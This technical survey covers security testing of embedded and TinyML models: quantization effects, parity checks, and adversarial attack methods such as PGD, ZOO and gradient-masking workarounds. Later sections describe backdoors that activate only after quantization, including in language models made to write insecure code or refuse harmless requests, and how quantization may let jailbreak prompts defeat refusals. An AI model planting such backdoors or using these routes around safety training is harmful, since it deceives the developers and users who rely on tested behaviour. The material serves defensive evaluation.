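# Security evaluation of embedded AI: measuring robustness and attack success on resource-constrained devices

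## Embedded AI and the attacks it faces

Embedded AI runs trained machine-learning models on small computers built into other products, such as a doorbell that detects people, a speaker that detects its wake word, or a sensor that monitors the sound of a pump for signs of wear. Because the model runs on the device, recordings don't have to leave the house or factory. Engineers call the field TinyML when it involves the smallest devices. Testing the security of embedded AI means attacking it under stated conditions and measuring how often the attack works and how much effort it takes.

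### The device and one inference

The usual target is a microcontroller, a whole computer on one chip. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024), an experimental study of attacks and defences on this hardware, describes the common build as a single processor core, flash memory that keeps its contents without power, and static RAM for working data. The chip has no memory management unit, the circuit that gives each program on a laptop its own address space, so it cannot run a Unix-like operating system. The model, the sensor driver and the rest of the product's code are usually in one firmware image. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the field's main benchmark, gives typical clock speeds of 10 to 250 MHz and a power draw under 50 milliwatts. *TinySeg* (2024) puts memory at less than a megabyte.

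Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, used three such boards from STMicroelectronics, each with a small camera. The camera delivers up to 30 frames a second. A direct-memory-access controller copies each frame into a buffer in RAM without occupying the processor, and the neural network takes its input from that buffer. When the network has finished, the firmware changes the voltage on an output pin. An outsider can see this change but not the computation behind it. In a product, the pin might wake a larger processor or release a lock.

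Many devices run their models with TensorFlow Lite Micro, Google's runtime for microcontrollers. According to *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (2020), the application starts by giving an interpreter the model and one contiguous block of memory, the "arena", from which the interpreter takes all its working space. For each input, the application invokes the interpreter, which carries out the network's operations and returns control. The application then reads the scores from an output array. According to *EdgeMark* (2025), the bare interpreter fits in under 2 kB and needs neither an operating system nor dynamic memory allocation.

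### Quantization

Developers train a network on ordinary computers with 32-bit floating-point numbers. This is the float model. Before it goes onto the device they convert it, usually to 8-bit integers, and compile the result into the firmware as the deployed model. The conversion is called quantization: a small set of integer levels replaces the floating-point weights and activations (the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer). Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out the scheme that TensorFlow Lite adopted:

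real value = scale × (integer − zero point)

The scale is a positive number equal to the distance between neighbouring levels. The zero point is the integer that represents a real value of exactly 0. To convert a real value to an integer, the converter divides it by the scale, rounds to the nearest integer, adds the zero point and clips the result to the permitted range.

The last layer of a person detector turns the network's raw scores into probabilities. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* (LiteRT is the new name of TensorFlow Lite) fixes the scale of that output at 1/256 and its zero point at −128. If the float model gives "person" a probability of 0.9, dividing by 1/256 gives 230.4, which rounds to 230, and adding −128 gives 102, the integer the device holds. Converting it back gives (102 + 128)/256, or about 0.8984. The error of 0.0016 is smaller than half the scale,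 the upper bound that *Training Integer-Only Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) states for this kind of rounding. A probability of 1.0 would need the integer 128, but a signed byte holds at most 127, so the value clips to 127 and reads back as 0.996. Two slightly different inputs can also produce the same integer. An attack that relies on tiny changes in the score then gets no signal, which is one cause of gradient masking.

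The rounding happens at every layer. In a convolution, the processor multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations and adds the products in a 32-bit accumulator. It then multiplies the sum by a constant that depends only on the scales, rounds the result, and clamps it to the 8-bit range. The deployed model therefore computes a slightly different function from the float model and makes its own errors.

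In return, developers get a model that takes about a quarter of the storage and runs much faster. *Edge Impulse* (2022) reports speeds for a keyword-spotting network on three boards. The 8-bit version ran almost nine times as fast as the float version on an Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense, five times as fast on a Raspberry Pi Pico and twice as fast on an ESP-EYE. The loss in accuracy is small. Costa and Pinto's image classifier scored 88.3% as a float model and 87.5% in 8 bits, and their detector of coffee-plant diseases scored 97% in both forms.

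### The tasks that most studies use

Much of the security research on these devices borrows its models from MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark suite built to compare the speed, energy use and accuracy of hardware, not its security. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite with four tasks, each with a public dataset, a reference model and a minimum quality target.

| Task | Input | Reference model and size | Quality of the reference model | Minimum |
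|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | Speech as 49 × 10 sound features, 12 classes | Small convolutional network, 52.5 KB | 92.2%; 91.6% quantized | 90% |
| Visual Wake Words | 96 × 96 image, person or no person | MobileNetV1, 325 KB | About 86% | 80% |
| Image classification (CIFAR-10) | 32 × 32 colour image, 10 classes | Reduced ResNet, 96 KB | 86.5% on 200 images | 85% |
| Anomaly detection | Sound of a toy car, 640 values at a time | Autoencoder, 270 KB | AUC 0.88; 0.86 quantized | AUC 0.85 |

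Unlike the other three models, the autoencoder assigns no class. It learns to reproduce the sound of a healthy machine, and a large reproduction error counts as a sign of a fault. Its performance measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty recording gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one.

Version 1.3, whose results MLCommons (2025) published in September 2025, added a fifth task. The device must detect the word "Marvin", which occurs 50 times in a synthetic 20-minute recording that also contains music, speech and traffic noise. A detection counts only if it comes within one second of the end of the word. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* allows up to eight false alarms and eight misses.

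Security researchers have used these tasks unevenly. Costa and Pinto used the two image tasks and added the coffee dataset, reasoning that effects on images are easy to see. Huckelberry and colleagues used the same two image tasks. Neither study covers attacks on keyword spotters or machine monitors, although both are common products.

### Adversarial examples and how to score them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a measure. Write the original image as a list of numbers x, each between 0 and 1, and the altered image as x′. Two measures recur:

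- L∞ = the largest |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, the biggest change to any single number.
- L2 = √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)², the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.

Researchers usually write the limit on an attack as ε. Huckelberry and colleagues set ε = 8/255 in L∞, so no colour value could change by more than 8 of its 255 steps. L∞ and L2 can rank attacks differently, because an L∞ limit permits a small change everywhere, while an L2 limit also permits a large change in a few places. L2 distance also grows with the size of the image, so an L2 limit copied from one task to another may not be equally strict. If every value changes by the full 8/255, the L2 distance is about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 5.2 for a colour image from Visual Wake Words.

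Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with no attack. Robust accuracy, which Costa and Pinto call adversarial accuracy, is the same share under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and it depends on which attempts are counted. In one experiment, Huckelberry and colleagues altered 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the number that the 8-bit model classified correctly fell from 853 (85.3%) to 380 (38.0%). Assuming that no image went from wrong to right, the attack caused 473 new errors. This is a success rate of 55% among the images that the model had classified correctly, or 47% among all images. Counting every wrong answer after the attack, including the 147 that were already wrong, gives 62%.

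Robust accuracy means little without the accuracy of random guessing and the size of the change the attack makes to the input. A score of 50% is no better than guessing on Visual Wake Words, but on CIFAR-10, where guessing yields 10%, it shows that the model still works to some degree. Costa and Pinto ran the same label-only attack on the float and 8-bit versions of their coffee model and reduced both to about 2% accuracy or less. By that measure the two are equally weak, but the attack needed an average L2 change of 7.15 for the float model and 25.56 for the 8-bit one.

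### Goal, capability and knowledge

A robustness figure holds only against a particular attacker. A threat model is a description of that attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attacker may want to cause any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). A competitor may instead want a copy of the model. Costa and Pinto tested only untargeted attacks. They left out tampering with the training data because models for these devices are still trained mostly on cloud-like systems.

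Capability covers what the attacker can access and for how long. Huckelberry and colleagues assume temporary physical access to the device, enough to bypass the camera and feed digital images into the hardware interface, but not necessarily enough to read out the firmware. Their attacker monitors the output pins and could also monitor the power consumption or the timing of Wi-Fi packets. This attacker has more control over the input than a passer-by holding up a printed picture, whose changes must still work despite the effects of the lens, the lighting and the viewing angle.

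Papers describe the attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box, but they use these terms inconsistently. It is safer to state what the attacker receives.

| Access | What the attacker has | Term in Costa and Pinto | Where the term misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Architecture, weights, scales and zero points | White-box | Their "white-box" results come from attacks computed on the float model and carried over to the quantized one |
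| Score | A probability for each class | Gray-box | Many other papers call any attack that only queries the model "black-box" |
| Label-only | The final decision | Black-box | Huckelberry and colleagues attack a label-only target but list their method as "white-box" |

The explanation for the last entry is that Huckelberry and colleagues query the device, use its answers to train a surrogate model, and attack the surrogate, to which they have full access. They then try the resulting images on the device, which makes this a transfer attack. They assume that even their label-only attacker knows the target uses 8-bit integers and has images like those in its training data. In the experiment, the 50,000 query images came from the training set itself, so an attacker who had to collect similar images might do worse.

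### Four places to attack

Researchers have studied attacks on the input most. Huckelberry and colleagues give the example of a sticker on a number plate that hides the car from a parking-fee detector, but their experiments, like Costa and Pinto's, changed digital images and used no printed stickers.

The second target is the stored weights. A burglar with time alone at a smart lock might corrupt the memory that holds its face-recognition model until the lock accepts a stranger. Flipping the top bit of one byte, for example, turns a weight of 5 into −123. The running code is a third target. A brief dip in the supply voltage can make a processor skip an instruction, and if that instruction switches on the burglar alarm, the alarm stays off even when the network has correctly detected a person.

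The fourth place is leakage, where the attacker observes the device without changing anything. A rival manufacturer can buy a voice-controlled toy, record its power use or electromagnetic emissions while it listens, and work out the structure of the neural network inside. Attacks on hardware were familiar before TinyML. *TinyML Security* (2024) cites work on recovering network architectures from electromagnetic emissions, extracting firmware from connected devices, and injecting faults to defeat secure boot, the check that a device runs only approved code.

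Attacks at these places require different skills, and different research communities study them. *Physical and Intrinsic Security of Embedded Neural Networks*, from PICTURE, a French project that began in 2021 under the research institute CEA-Leti, argues that work on algorithmic and physical attacks remains too separate, and that defenders should prepare for attacks that combine the two. For example, an attacker who has learned the network's architecture from a power trace can build a better surrogate model for an attack on the input.

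### How the device differs from a cloud service

A cloud provider controls physical access to its model, can log and limit queries, and can replace a weak model overnight. The owner of an embedded device may be the attacker, who can open the case and query the model without anyone monitoring it. The hardware limits how fast this attacker can work: at the speeds that Huckelberry and colleagues measured, 50,000 queries to the CIFAR-10 model take about half an hour on their fastest board and 3.4 hours on their slowest. The maker often finds it difficult or impossible to update the firmware, so a weakness may last as long as the product does. Since every unit of a product typically carries the same model, an attack developed on one shop-bought doorbell is likely to work on all the others. This can make an attack worthwhile even if it has a low success rate or takes a week of laboratory work to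 develop.

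## Testing the model that runs on the device

An attacker who buys a smart doorbell gets the model that runs on it. Testers often start from the original floating-point model, because it runs on an ordinary computer and works with standard attack software. Converting that model for the device can change how it responds to attacks, so the test results may not hold for the product. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether they do.

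Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted five public models with four common tools and compared every decision with the original model's. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic reproduced every decision. Four 8-bit conversions of image models kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original, but each changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of the decisions. In one of these, a ResNet-50 classifier, accuracy fell by 0.15 points while about 320 of 7,854 decisions changed. The conversion corrected 102 errors, introduced 114 new ones, and replaced one wrong class with another in roughly a hundred cases.

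Most of the answers that changed after conversion had been near-ties. For one photograph, the float model gave golden retriever a probability of 0.14 and cocker spaniel 0.12. After conversion, golden retriever had 0.12 and cocker spaniel 0.16. Many attacks search for the smallest change to an image that switches the model's answer, so the images they produce are also near-ties. Conversion should therefore change the model's answer more often on attacked images than on ordinary ones.

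Rane's models are larger than those on most microcontrollers, and the tests ran on PC processors. On small boards the gap can be much wider. *MicroBi-ConvLSTM* (2026) reports that the 8-bit version of TinierHAR, a network that recognises human activity from motion sensors, had only 54.2% parity with the original. The float version fully matched the original on all seven datasets where it ran on a Raspberry Pi Pico 2.

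### What each conversion step can change

The converter usually begins by merging layers. Batch normalization, for example, rescales each channel of a convolution's output, and the converter can build it into the convolution itself. If μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β the scale and shift learned in training, then

new weight = γ × weight / σ
new bias = β + γ × (bias − μ) / σ

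The output stays the same in exact arithmetic, but the spread of the weights changes because a channel with a small σ ends up with large weights.

Differences in weight range between channels matter when the converter rounds. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 1.27 and all channels share a scale of 0.01. A channel whose weights lie between −0.05 and 0.05 then has only 11 distinct values, whereas its own scale would give it 255. The same float model can therefore become two different 8-bit models, depending on whether channels share a scale. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (Yadav, 2026) used a separate scale for each channel. *Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power µNPUs* (Millar, Huang et al., 2025) used one scale for all channels so that its models would run on every chip in the comparison.

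The converter sets the range for each layer's activations by running a few hundred sample inputs through the float model and recording the values, a step called calibration. The device clips any activation outside that range. Because the samples are ordinary inputs, an attacked input may push an activation past the limit, where the deployed model saturates but the float model would still respond. The choice of samples also affects individual decisions. Rane built the 8-bit ResNet-50 twice, using different sets of 256 images, and the two builds classified 3.44% of the test images differently.

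Even with the same samples, converting a model again may produce a different file. Yadav converted one set of weights thirteen times and got thirteen different checksums, though the accuracy never changed. A tester should therefore take the model file from the firmware release instead of converting the float model again.

Next, the device's compiler replaces operations that the chip can't run. Millar and colleagues tested an NXP chip whose neural accelerator has no softmax (the function that turns raw scores into probabilities), so they moved that step to the main processor. Other replacements can ruin the model without warning. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran a model that already contained its scales on a Qualcomm accelerator. The accelerator ignored the scales and ran without an error, but accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005. Another vendor's compiler rejected the same kind of file,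 which is much better because it reveals the problem.

The chip then carries out each operation with a kernel, a routine written for that processor. Kernels add up the 8-bit products exactly, but they can round differently when they scale the sum back to 8 bits. Shin ran one 8-bit ResNet-50 file on several processors. Two processors with the same kernel gave the same answer on all 1,000 test images, while pairs with different kernels matched on 958 to 965. The float model gave identical answers on every pair measured. *MicroFlow* (2024) describes a smaller version of this effect, in which the intermediate results of two microcontroller runtimes occasionally differ by one integer unit.

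Some kernels are faulty. Yadav's main model crashed an ESP32-S3 board because the vendor's convolution kernel wrote past the end of its buffer. Further tests showed that a pooling kernel ignored the lower limit of a merged activation function at certain channel counts. None of the deployed models triggered that fault, but a different network could.

Preprocessing is easy to forget because it isn't in the model file. The firmware crops and resizes the camera image before the network receives it. If the firmware averages blocks of four pixels, an attack that raises two pixels in each block by 8 steps and lowers the other two by 8 cancels out. On a keyword spotter, an attacker with a loudspeaker can change the sound but can't directly set the 490 sound features.

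Even the final conversion to integers can differ between a test script and the firmware. Yadav's models take pixels scaled to between −1 and 1, with an input scale of 2/255 and a zero point of −1. Dividing a scaled pixel by the input scale gives p − 127.5, where p is the original level from 0 to 255, so the result is always halfway between two integers. The standard rounding function in C rounds halves away from zero, which keeps almost all the levels distinct. Python's rounds them to the nearest even number, which in exact arithmetic merges neighbouring levels in pairs and leaves only 129 of the 256. Small floating-point errors will break some of these ties. A Python test script could therefore give the model a much coarser image than the firmware does.

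### What rounding does to an attack

In the simpler case of an input step of 1/255, each pixel level has its own integer. Rounding removes a change of 0.4 of a step and turns a change of 0.6 into a whole step. A limit of 8/255 allows eight whole steps in either direction, or 17 possible values for most pixels, so rounding does not remove an attack that uses this range.

Costa and Pinto attacked their floating-point CIFAR-10 model and ran the resulting images on its 16-bit and 8-bit versions. They report the total change to each image. Dividing that total by the image's 3,072 colour values gives the average change per value, expressed here in steps of 1/255.

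| Attack | Average change in steps | Float accuracy | 16-bit accuracy | 8-bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.16 | 0.0% | 36.7% | 68.7% |
| C&W-L2 | 0.24 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| DeepFool | 0.27 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack | 0.78 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| C&W-L∞ | 1.11 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| GeoDA | 3.07 | 11.0% | 66.3% | 66.2% |

The three attacks with average changes well below half a step do little damage to the 8-bit model, which is consistent with rounding erasing most of those changes. But input rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the 16-bit model's steps are about 256 times finer and preserve even these tiny changes, yet that model still classified 34% to 46% of the images correctly. GeoDA, which changes pixels by three 8-bit steps on average, also transfers poorly. This is probably because these attacks stop just beyond the float model's decision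 boundary, and conversion moves that boundary slightly.

A tester who ran DeepFool on the float model and reported 78.4% robust accuracy for the 8-bit model would badly overstate the 8-bit model's robustness. The 8-bit model scored only 5.6% against C&W-L∞, and viewers would not notice the changes made by either attack.

In *Enhancing TinyML Security*, Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024) attacked a digit classifier on a PC and then on a Raspberry Pi, and found no noticeable difference. At a strength of 0.31, the attack changed 67.9% of the answers on both machines. This seems to contradict all of the above, but they don't state whether the model on the device was quantized, and a float model would be expected to give the same results on both machines. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a strength of 0.31 also amounts to about 79 8-bit steps, which is far too much for rounding to matter.

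### Three places to run the test

A tester can simulate quantization by adding its rounding to the float model, run the integer model in an interpreter on a PC, or run it on the device itself.

| Place | Speed and cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Float model with simulated quantization | Fastest; handles many images at once and gives the attack approximate gradients; needs no board | Exact integer rescaling, replaced operations, device kernels, firmware preprocessing |
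| Integer interpreter on a PC | Needs the deployed file but no board; gives no gradients | Device kernels and their faults, firmware preprocessing |
| Physical device | Slowest; needs a board and test firmware | Differences on other chips or firmware versions; the cause of an error, unless the tester adds code to record each layer |

The differences in speed are large enough to affect how the whole evaluation is planned. Yadav's main model took 0.153 seconds per image on the ESP32-S3 and 1.80 seconds on an RP2040, the chip in the original Raspberry Pi Pico. Running 10,000 images once would take 25 minutes on the ESP32-S3 and five hours on the RP2040. An attack that needs 1,000 queries for each of 100 images would take a little over four hours on the ESP32-S3 and about 50 hours on the RP2040, not counting the time to send the images. It makes sense to develop attacks in simulation, run the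 promising ones on the integer interpreter, and use the device only for the final measurement.

The choice of interpreter kernels can also change a model's predictions. TensorFlow Lite has fast default kernels and slower reference kernels. On Yadav's main model, the default kernels classified 262 of 300 images correctly and the reference kernels 265, and six predictions differed. ML-EXray (2021) recommends treating any such accuracy gap in an 8-bit model as a bug, but small gaps seem common in practice. Yadav compared both sets of kernels on 430 models and found an average difference close to zero, though the difference for individual models ranged from −13 to +8 images.

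Neither set of kernels predicts the outputs of every board. After Yadav patched the faulty kernel, the ESP32-S3 reproduced the reference outputs exactly on 20 test images, but the RP2040 showed differences that a PC test would have missed. It chose a different class from the reference on two of the 20 images with one model, one image with another and none with the third, and individual outputs differed by up to 16 integer steps. Yadav recorded a checksum after every layer and found that the results matched bit for bit until the operation that averages each channel over the whole image.

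### A parity check

A parity check runs the same inputs through all three versions and counts how often their decisions differ. It takes little time and should come before any attack, because it shows which results from one version the tester can apply to another.

1. Fix the inputs. Save the exact bytes that enter the network, and separately test some raw camera images or recordings so that the firmware's preprocessing gets a check too.
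2. Include near-ties and attacked inputs along with ordinary ones.
3. Run everything through the simulated model, the integer interpreter with reference kernels, and the device.
4. For each pair of versions, divide the number of inputs with different decisions by the total. Report this disagreement rate with its confidence interval, separately for each kind of input.
5. If the interpreter and the device disagree, compare them layer by layer to find where the difference starts.

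The check is much more sensitive when it uses images that the model finds nearly tied between two classes. Rane picked the 200 training images on which the float model's top two probabilities were closest. After conversion to 8 bits, one ResNet-50 changed its answer on 51 of these, compared with 10 of 200 random images. The near-tie set flagged all 40 image-model builds that changed at least 0.5% of decisions, and it raised no false alarms on exact conversions. Rane chose the set before converting any model, so a maker can reuse it for every firmware release.

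Ordinary test images may also miss some disagreements. According to *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022), artificial shifts in the data increased the number of disagreements by up to 5.28%. This is a reason to add dark, blurred and rainy images when testing a doorbell.

If two versions of the model agree on all 20 test inputs, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With no disagreement on 7,854 images, the upper limit is 0.04%. Comparing the raw integer outputs provides more information from a small sample, but only if they haven't saturated. In Yadav's ESP32-S3 test, all 120 final outputs matched, but 111 were at the lowest or highest possible integer, where a match means little. Yadav therefore also compared the 120 values before softmax, none of which had saturated, and they all matched too.

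### Models that misbehave only after quantization

The differences described so far arise by accident during conversion, but an attacker who supplies the float model can create them on purpose. This is a realistic threat for a manufacturer that downloads a trained model, tests it in floating point and then quantizes it for the product.

The attack works because many float models convert to the same integer model. With a scale of 0.01, every weight between 0.365 and 0.375 becomes the integer 37. The attacker first trains a model that misbehaves, quantizes it, and works out the range of float values that would round to each weight's integer. They then retrain the float model until it behaves well, keeping every weight within its range. The manufacturer therefore tests a float model that behaves well, but converting it to integers restores the harmful behavior.

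*Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong et al., 2021) demonstrated the threat on image classifiers with a slightly different method. It trained the floating-point and quantized versions together, rewarding normal behaviour in the floating-point version and the attacker's chosen behaviour in the quantized one. Once quantized, the resulting models lost much of their accuracy, misclassified particular inputs, or responded to a hidden trigger. The same manipulated model could show the attacker's behaviour under several quantization schemes, so switching converters is not a reliable defence.

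*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) applied the interval method to language models. The models behaved normally at full precision, but after quantization they wrote insecure code, inserted the attacker's content into answers, or refused harmless requests.

A parity check would easily catch a general loss of accuracy. A few misclassifications chosen by an attacker are harder to find, because even an untampered conversion may change 2% to 4% of decisions. A hidden trigger is harder still to find, because the float and quantized models can agree on every test image if none contains the trigger. Searches for hidden triggers therefore need to run on the quantized model, even if the float model has already passed.

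### Refusals in language models on phones and small boards

Language models on phones and small boards often use 4-bit weights, which have 16 levels instead of the 256 in 8-bit weights. At this lower precision, a model that refuses a dangerous request at full precision may or may not still refuse it on the device.

Huang, Li and colleagues argue in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) that quantization weakens refusals. Quantization adds a small rounding error at each layer. These errors mostly cancel on ordinary prompts, but they can add to the effect of a prompt written to defeat the model's safety training, and the combined effect can grow from layer to layer until the model complies. Huang and colleagues also expect attacks prepared on a full-precision copy to succeed more often against the quantized model.

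Results from small image classifiers suggest the opposite effect, although the mechanism is plausible. Costa and Pinto prepared AutoAttack, DeepFool and the other full-access attacks in their transfer tests on the float model. On all three tasks, these attacks did less damage to the 8-bit model than to the float model. The results don't settle the question for language models, because the classifiers are tiny and 8-bit rounding is much finer than 4-bit, but they do show that the direction of the effect can't be assumed without measuring it.

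After the parity check, the tester can give the full-precision and deployed models the same harmful and harmless requests, with the same system instructions and with random sampling switched off. The tester counts separately the harmful requests that only the deployed model answers and those that only the full-precision model answers. If each model answers 5 of 200 harmful requests that the other refuses, their overall refusal rates are the same, but an attacker has gained five prompts that work on the deployed model. The harmless requests show whether the deployed model has started to refuse too much.

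The final test run has to happen on the phone or board itself. A language model chooses each word based partly on the words it has already written, so one small numerical difference can change the rest of the answer. Shin cites an experiment by Chen that changed only the 8-bit multiplication kernel in a language-model server. Each version reproduced its own answers exactly, but none of the texts were identical between the two versions.

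## Input attacks strong enough for quantized models

A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is, even when the tester attacks the right version of the model. Any attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a model that classifies an image correctly under one attack may misclassify it under another. Rounding makes this problem worse, since several standard attacks fail on quantized models for reasons unrelated to their robustness.

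Costa and Pinto ran the Square Attack with an L∞ limit on their CIFAR-10 classifier. It left the float model with 6.1% accuracy and the 8-bit model with 82.3%. The Boundary Attack left them with 7.7% and 6.5%, so testing with the Square Attack alone would have made the 8-bit model look robust.

### How rounding hides the gradient

An attacker with full access usually follows the gradient. For each input value, the gradient gives the rate at which the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) rises as that value increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses it once:

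x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Every value moves by the full limit ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α × sign(gradient of the loss at xₜ))

The clipping keeps the image within ε of the original. PGD often starts from a random point within that distance, and a tester can restart it from several such points.

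In a quantized model, the output changes in steps as an input value rises. Huckelberry and colleagues point out that the gradient is exactly zero on the flat part of each step and undefined at the jump. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image and the model's accuracy does not drop. This is called gradient masking, because the model looks robust when the attack simply lacks a usable gradient.

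Costa and Pinto estimated gradients for their CIFAR-10 models and found 70.20% zeros in the float model, 72.68% in the 16-bit model and 88.18% in the 8-bit model. The high figure for the float model suggests that rounding is not the only cause. Very confident predictions probably also contribute, because a small change to the image barely affects them.

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, concluded that quantization offers no robust protection and causes severe gradient masking, which they attribute to the rounding of activations. Rounded weights stay fixed during an attack, so if only the weights are rounded and the activations remain floating-point, the network's output still changes smoothly with its input.

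### A worked case: the ZOO attack

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimization, is an attack for someone who sees the class scores but not the weights. It estimates the gradient by raising and lowering one input value at a time:

gradientᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ selects the i-th input value, h is a small constant, and f is a quantity the attack calculates from the scores. Estimating the gradient takes two queries per input value, or 6,144 for a whole CIFAR-10 image, so ZOO works on a few values at a time.

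Suppose the model's input step is 1/255, about 0.0039, and a pixel is at level 100. The estimate then depends heavily on h:

- With h = 0.001, a quarter of a step, both x + h and x − h round to level 100. The two scores are identical and the estimate is zero.
- With h = 0.002, just over half a step, the values round to 101 and 99. The numerator covers two whole steps but the denominator only about one, so the estimate is twice as large as it should be.
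- With h = 1/255, the values are exactly 101 and 99, and the estimate is correct for that interval.

A different input scale can have the opposite effect. In Yadav's models, every pixel falls exactly halfway between two integers, so even a tiny h crosses a rounding threshold. With h = 0.0001, the numerator contains the effect of a whole input step of 0.0078 while the denominator is 0.0002, so the estimate is 39 times too large.

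The scores can also hide the gradient. With the usual output scale of 1/256, once the true class has a probability above about 0.998, its score is the highest integer and every other score is the lowest. A small change to the image then doesn't change any score, even if h is well chosen.

Costa and Pinto list ZOO's iterations, search steps and initial constant, but not h. On the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model, the average number of changed values was zero, so the attack returned every image unchanged and accuracy stayed at the clean figure of 87.5%. Either an h below half a quantization step or saturated scores would explain this. The same attack cut accuracy to 24.7% on the float model and 72.0% on the 16-bit one. It changed pixels on the other two 8-bit models, so some of the gradient estimates there must have been non-zero.

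Setting h to at least one input step solves the first problem. Using the logits, the raw scores before softmax, avoids the saturated outputs if the tester can read them. A change to a single pixel may still disappear when a later layer rounds its result. Bernhard and colleagues also used SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient by changing all the input values at once in random directions. The combined change is more likely to remain after rounding, and one estimate takes only two queries.

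### Restoring a useful gradient

With full access, a tester can instead give the attack an artificial gradient for the rounding step. The straight-through estimator does this by rounding as usual when the model calculates its answer, but ignoring the rounding when the software calculates the gradient. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, write it as:

y = x + stop_gradient(Quantize(x) − x)

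The software treats the part inside stop_gradient as a constant. When it calculates y, the two x terms cancel and leave the rounded value. When it differentiates, only the first x contributes, with a slope of 1. For example, with a step of 0.1, an activation of 0.23 rounds to 0.2. If the loss rises by 3 for each unit of y, the estimator returns a gradient of 3, although the true gradient through the rounding is zero. Where the model clips its activations, the slope should be zero.

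With this estimator, Lin and colleagues found that quantized models were easier to fool than full-precision ones. Their large CIFAR-10 classifier scored 94.8% on clean images at full precision and 94.7% with 5-bit activations. FGSM with a limit of 8/255 reduced these accuracies to 39.3% and 30.2%, and a 4-bit version fell to 19.0%. They explain that rounding removes small disturbances but enlarges bigger ones, and that disturbances grow as they pass through the layers. When they applied 3-bit rounding after the first layer, it became harmful once the limit exceeded 3/255. Activations of 3 to 5 bits are much coarser than the 8 bits used on most microcontrollers, so the size of the effect may differ on those devices.

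Costa and Pinto ruled out the straight-through estimator for TensorFlow Lite Micro, arguing that its varying scales make an exact gradient impossible. They ran their full-access attacks on the float model instead. But an attack needs only a direction that usually raises the loss, not an exact gradient, and the tester can check the finished image on the integer model. A model with simulated quantization can provide such a direction using the real scales and zero points. The direction can still be wrong, since Bernhard and colleagues cite earlier work which found that straight-through gradients may not represent the true ones.

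The gradient can also vanish at the end of the network, where softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, studied this in binary networks, whose weights can only be −1 or 1. Their remedy is to multiply all the logits by a positive number β before softmax. The order of the classes stays the same, and so does the model's decision, but the gradient becomes:

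gradient of the loss = β × (p(β) − y) × J

In this formula, p(β) holds the probabilities after rescaling, y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and J contains the slope of each logit with respect to each input value. If the model gives the true class a probability of 1, p(β) − y is zero and so is the whole gradient.

If three logits are 20, 10 and 0 and the first class is correct, its probability is 0.99995 and the error is 0.00005. Multiplying the logits by β = 0.1 gives 2, 1 and 0, which lowers the probability to 0.67 and raises the error to 0.33. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient is enough. But if the logits are far enough apart, the computer rounds the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient becomes zero and has no sign.

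Gupta and Ajanthan choose β in two ways. The first sets it to 1 divided by the mean singular value of J, so that on average a change in the input neither grows nor shrinks on its way to the logits. It then keeps the true class's probability at least ρ below 1 by requiring:

β < −ln(ρ / ((d − 1)(1 − ρ))) / γ

Here d is the number of classes and γ is the gap between the largest and smallest logits. With their ρ of 0.01, ten classes and a gap of 20, β must be below 0.34. The second method tries a range of values and keeps the one that makes the gradient respond most strongly to small changes in the image.

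Either method broke networks that had looked robust. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 and 20 steps.

| Network | PGD, one start | PGD, 20 random starts | PGD with rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 27.0% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.0% | 59.3% | 0.01–0.02% |

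An arbitrary β can weaken an attack. On one binary network trained on adversarial examples, fixing β at 0.1 raised accuracy under PGD from 41.3% to 54.2%. Not every binary network masks its gradient, either. Gupta and Ajanthan found that ordinary PGD succeeded completely on ImageNet, where binary networks usually keep their first and last layers in floating point.

For an 8-bit model, the rescaling has to happen before softmax in a simulated model, because multiplying by β cannot restore a probability that the device has already rounded to its highest or lowest integer.

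### Attacks that use only scores or labels

The Square Attack needs no gradient, so researchers often use it to check for gradient masking. It adds a randomly placed square of colour to the image, queries the model for its scores, and keeps the square if the model's error has increased. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule.

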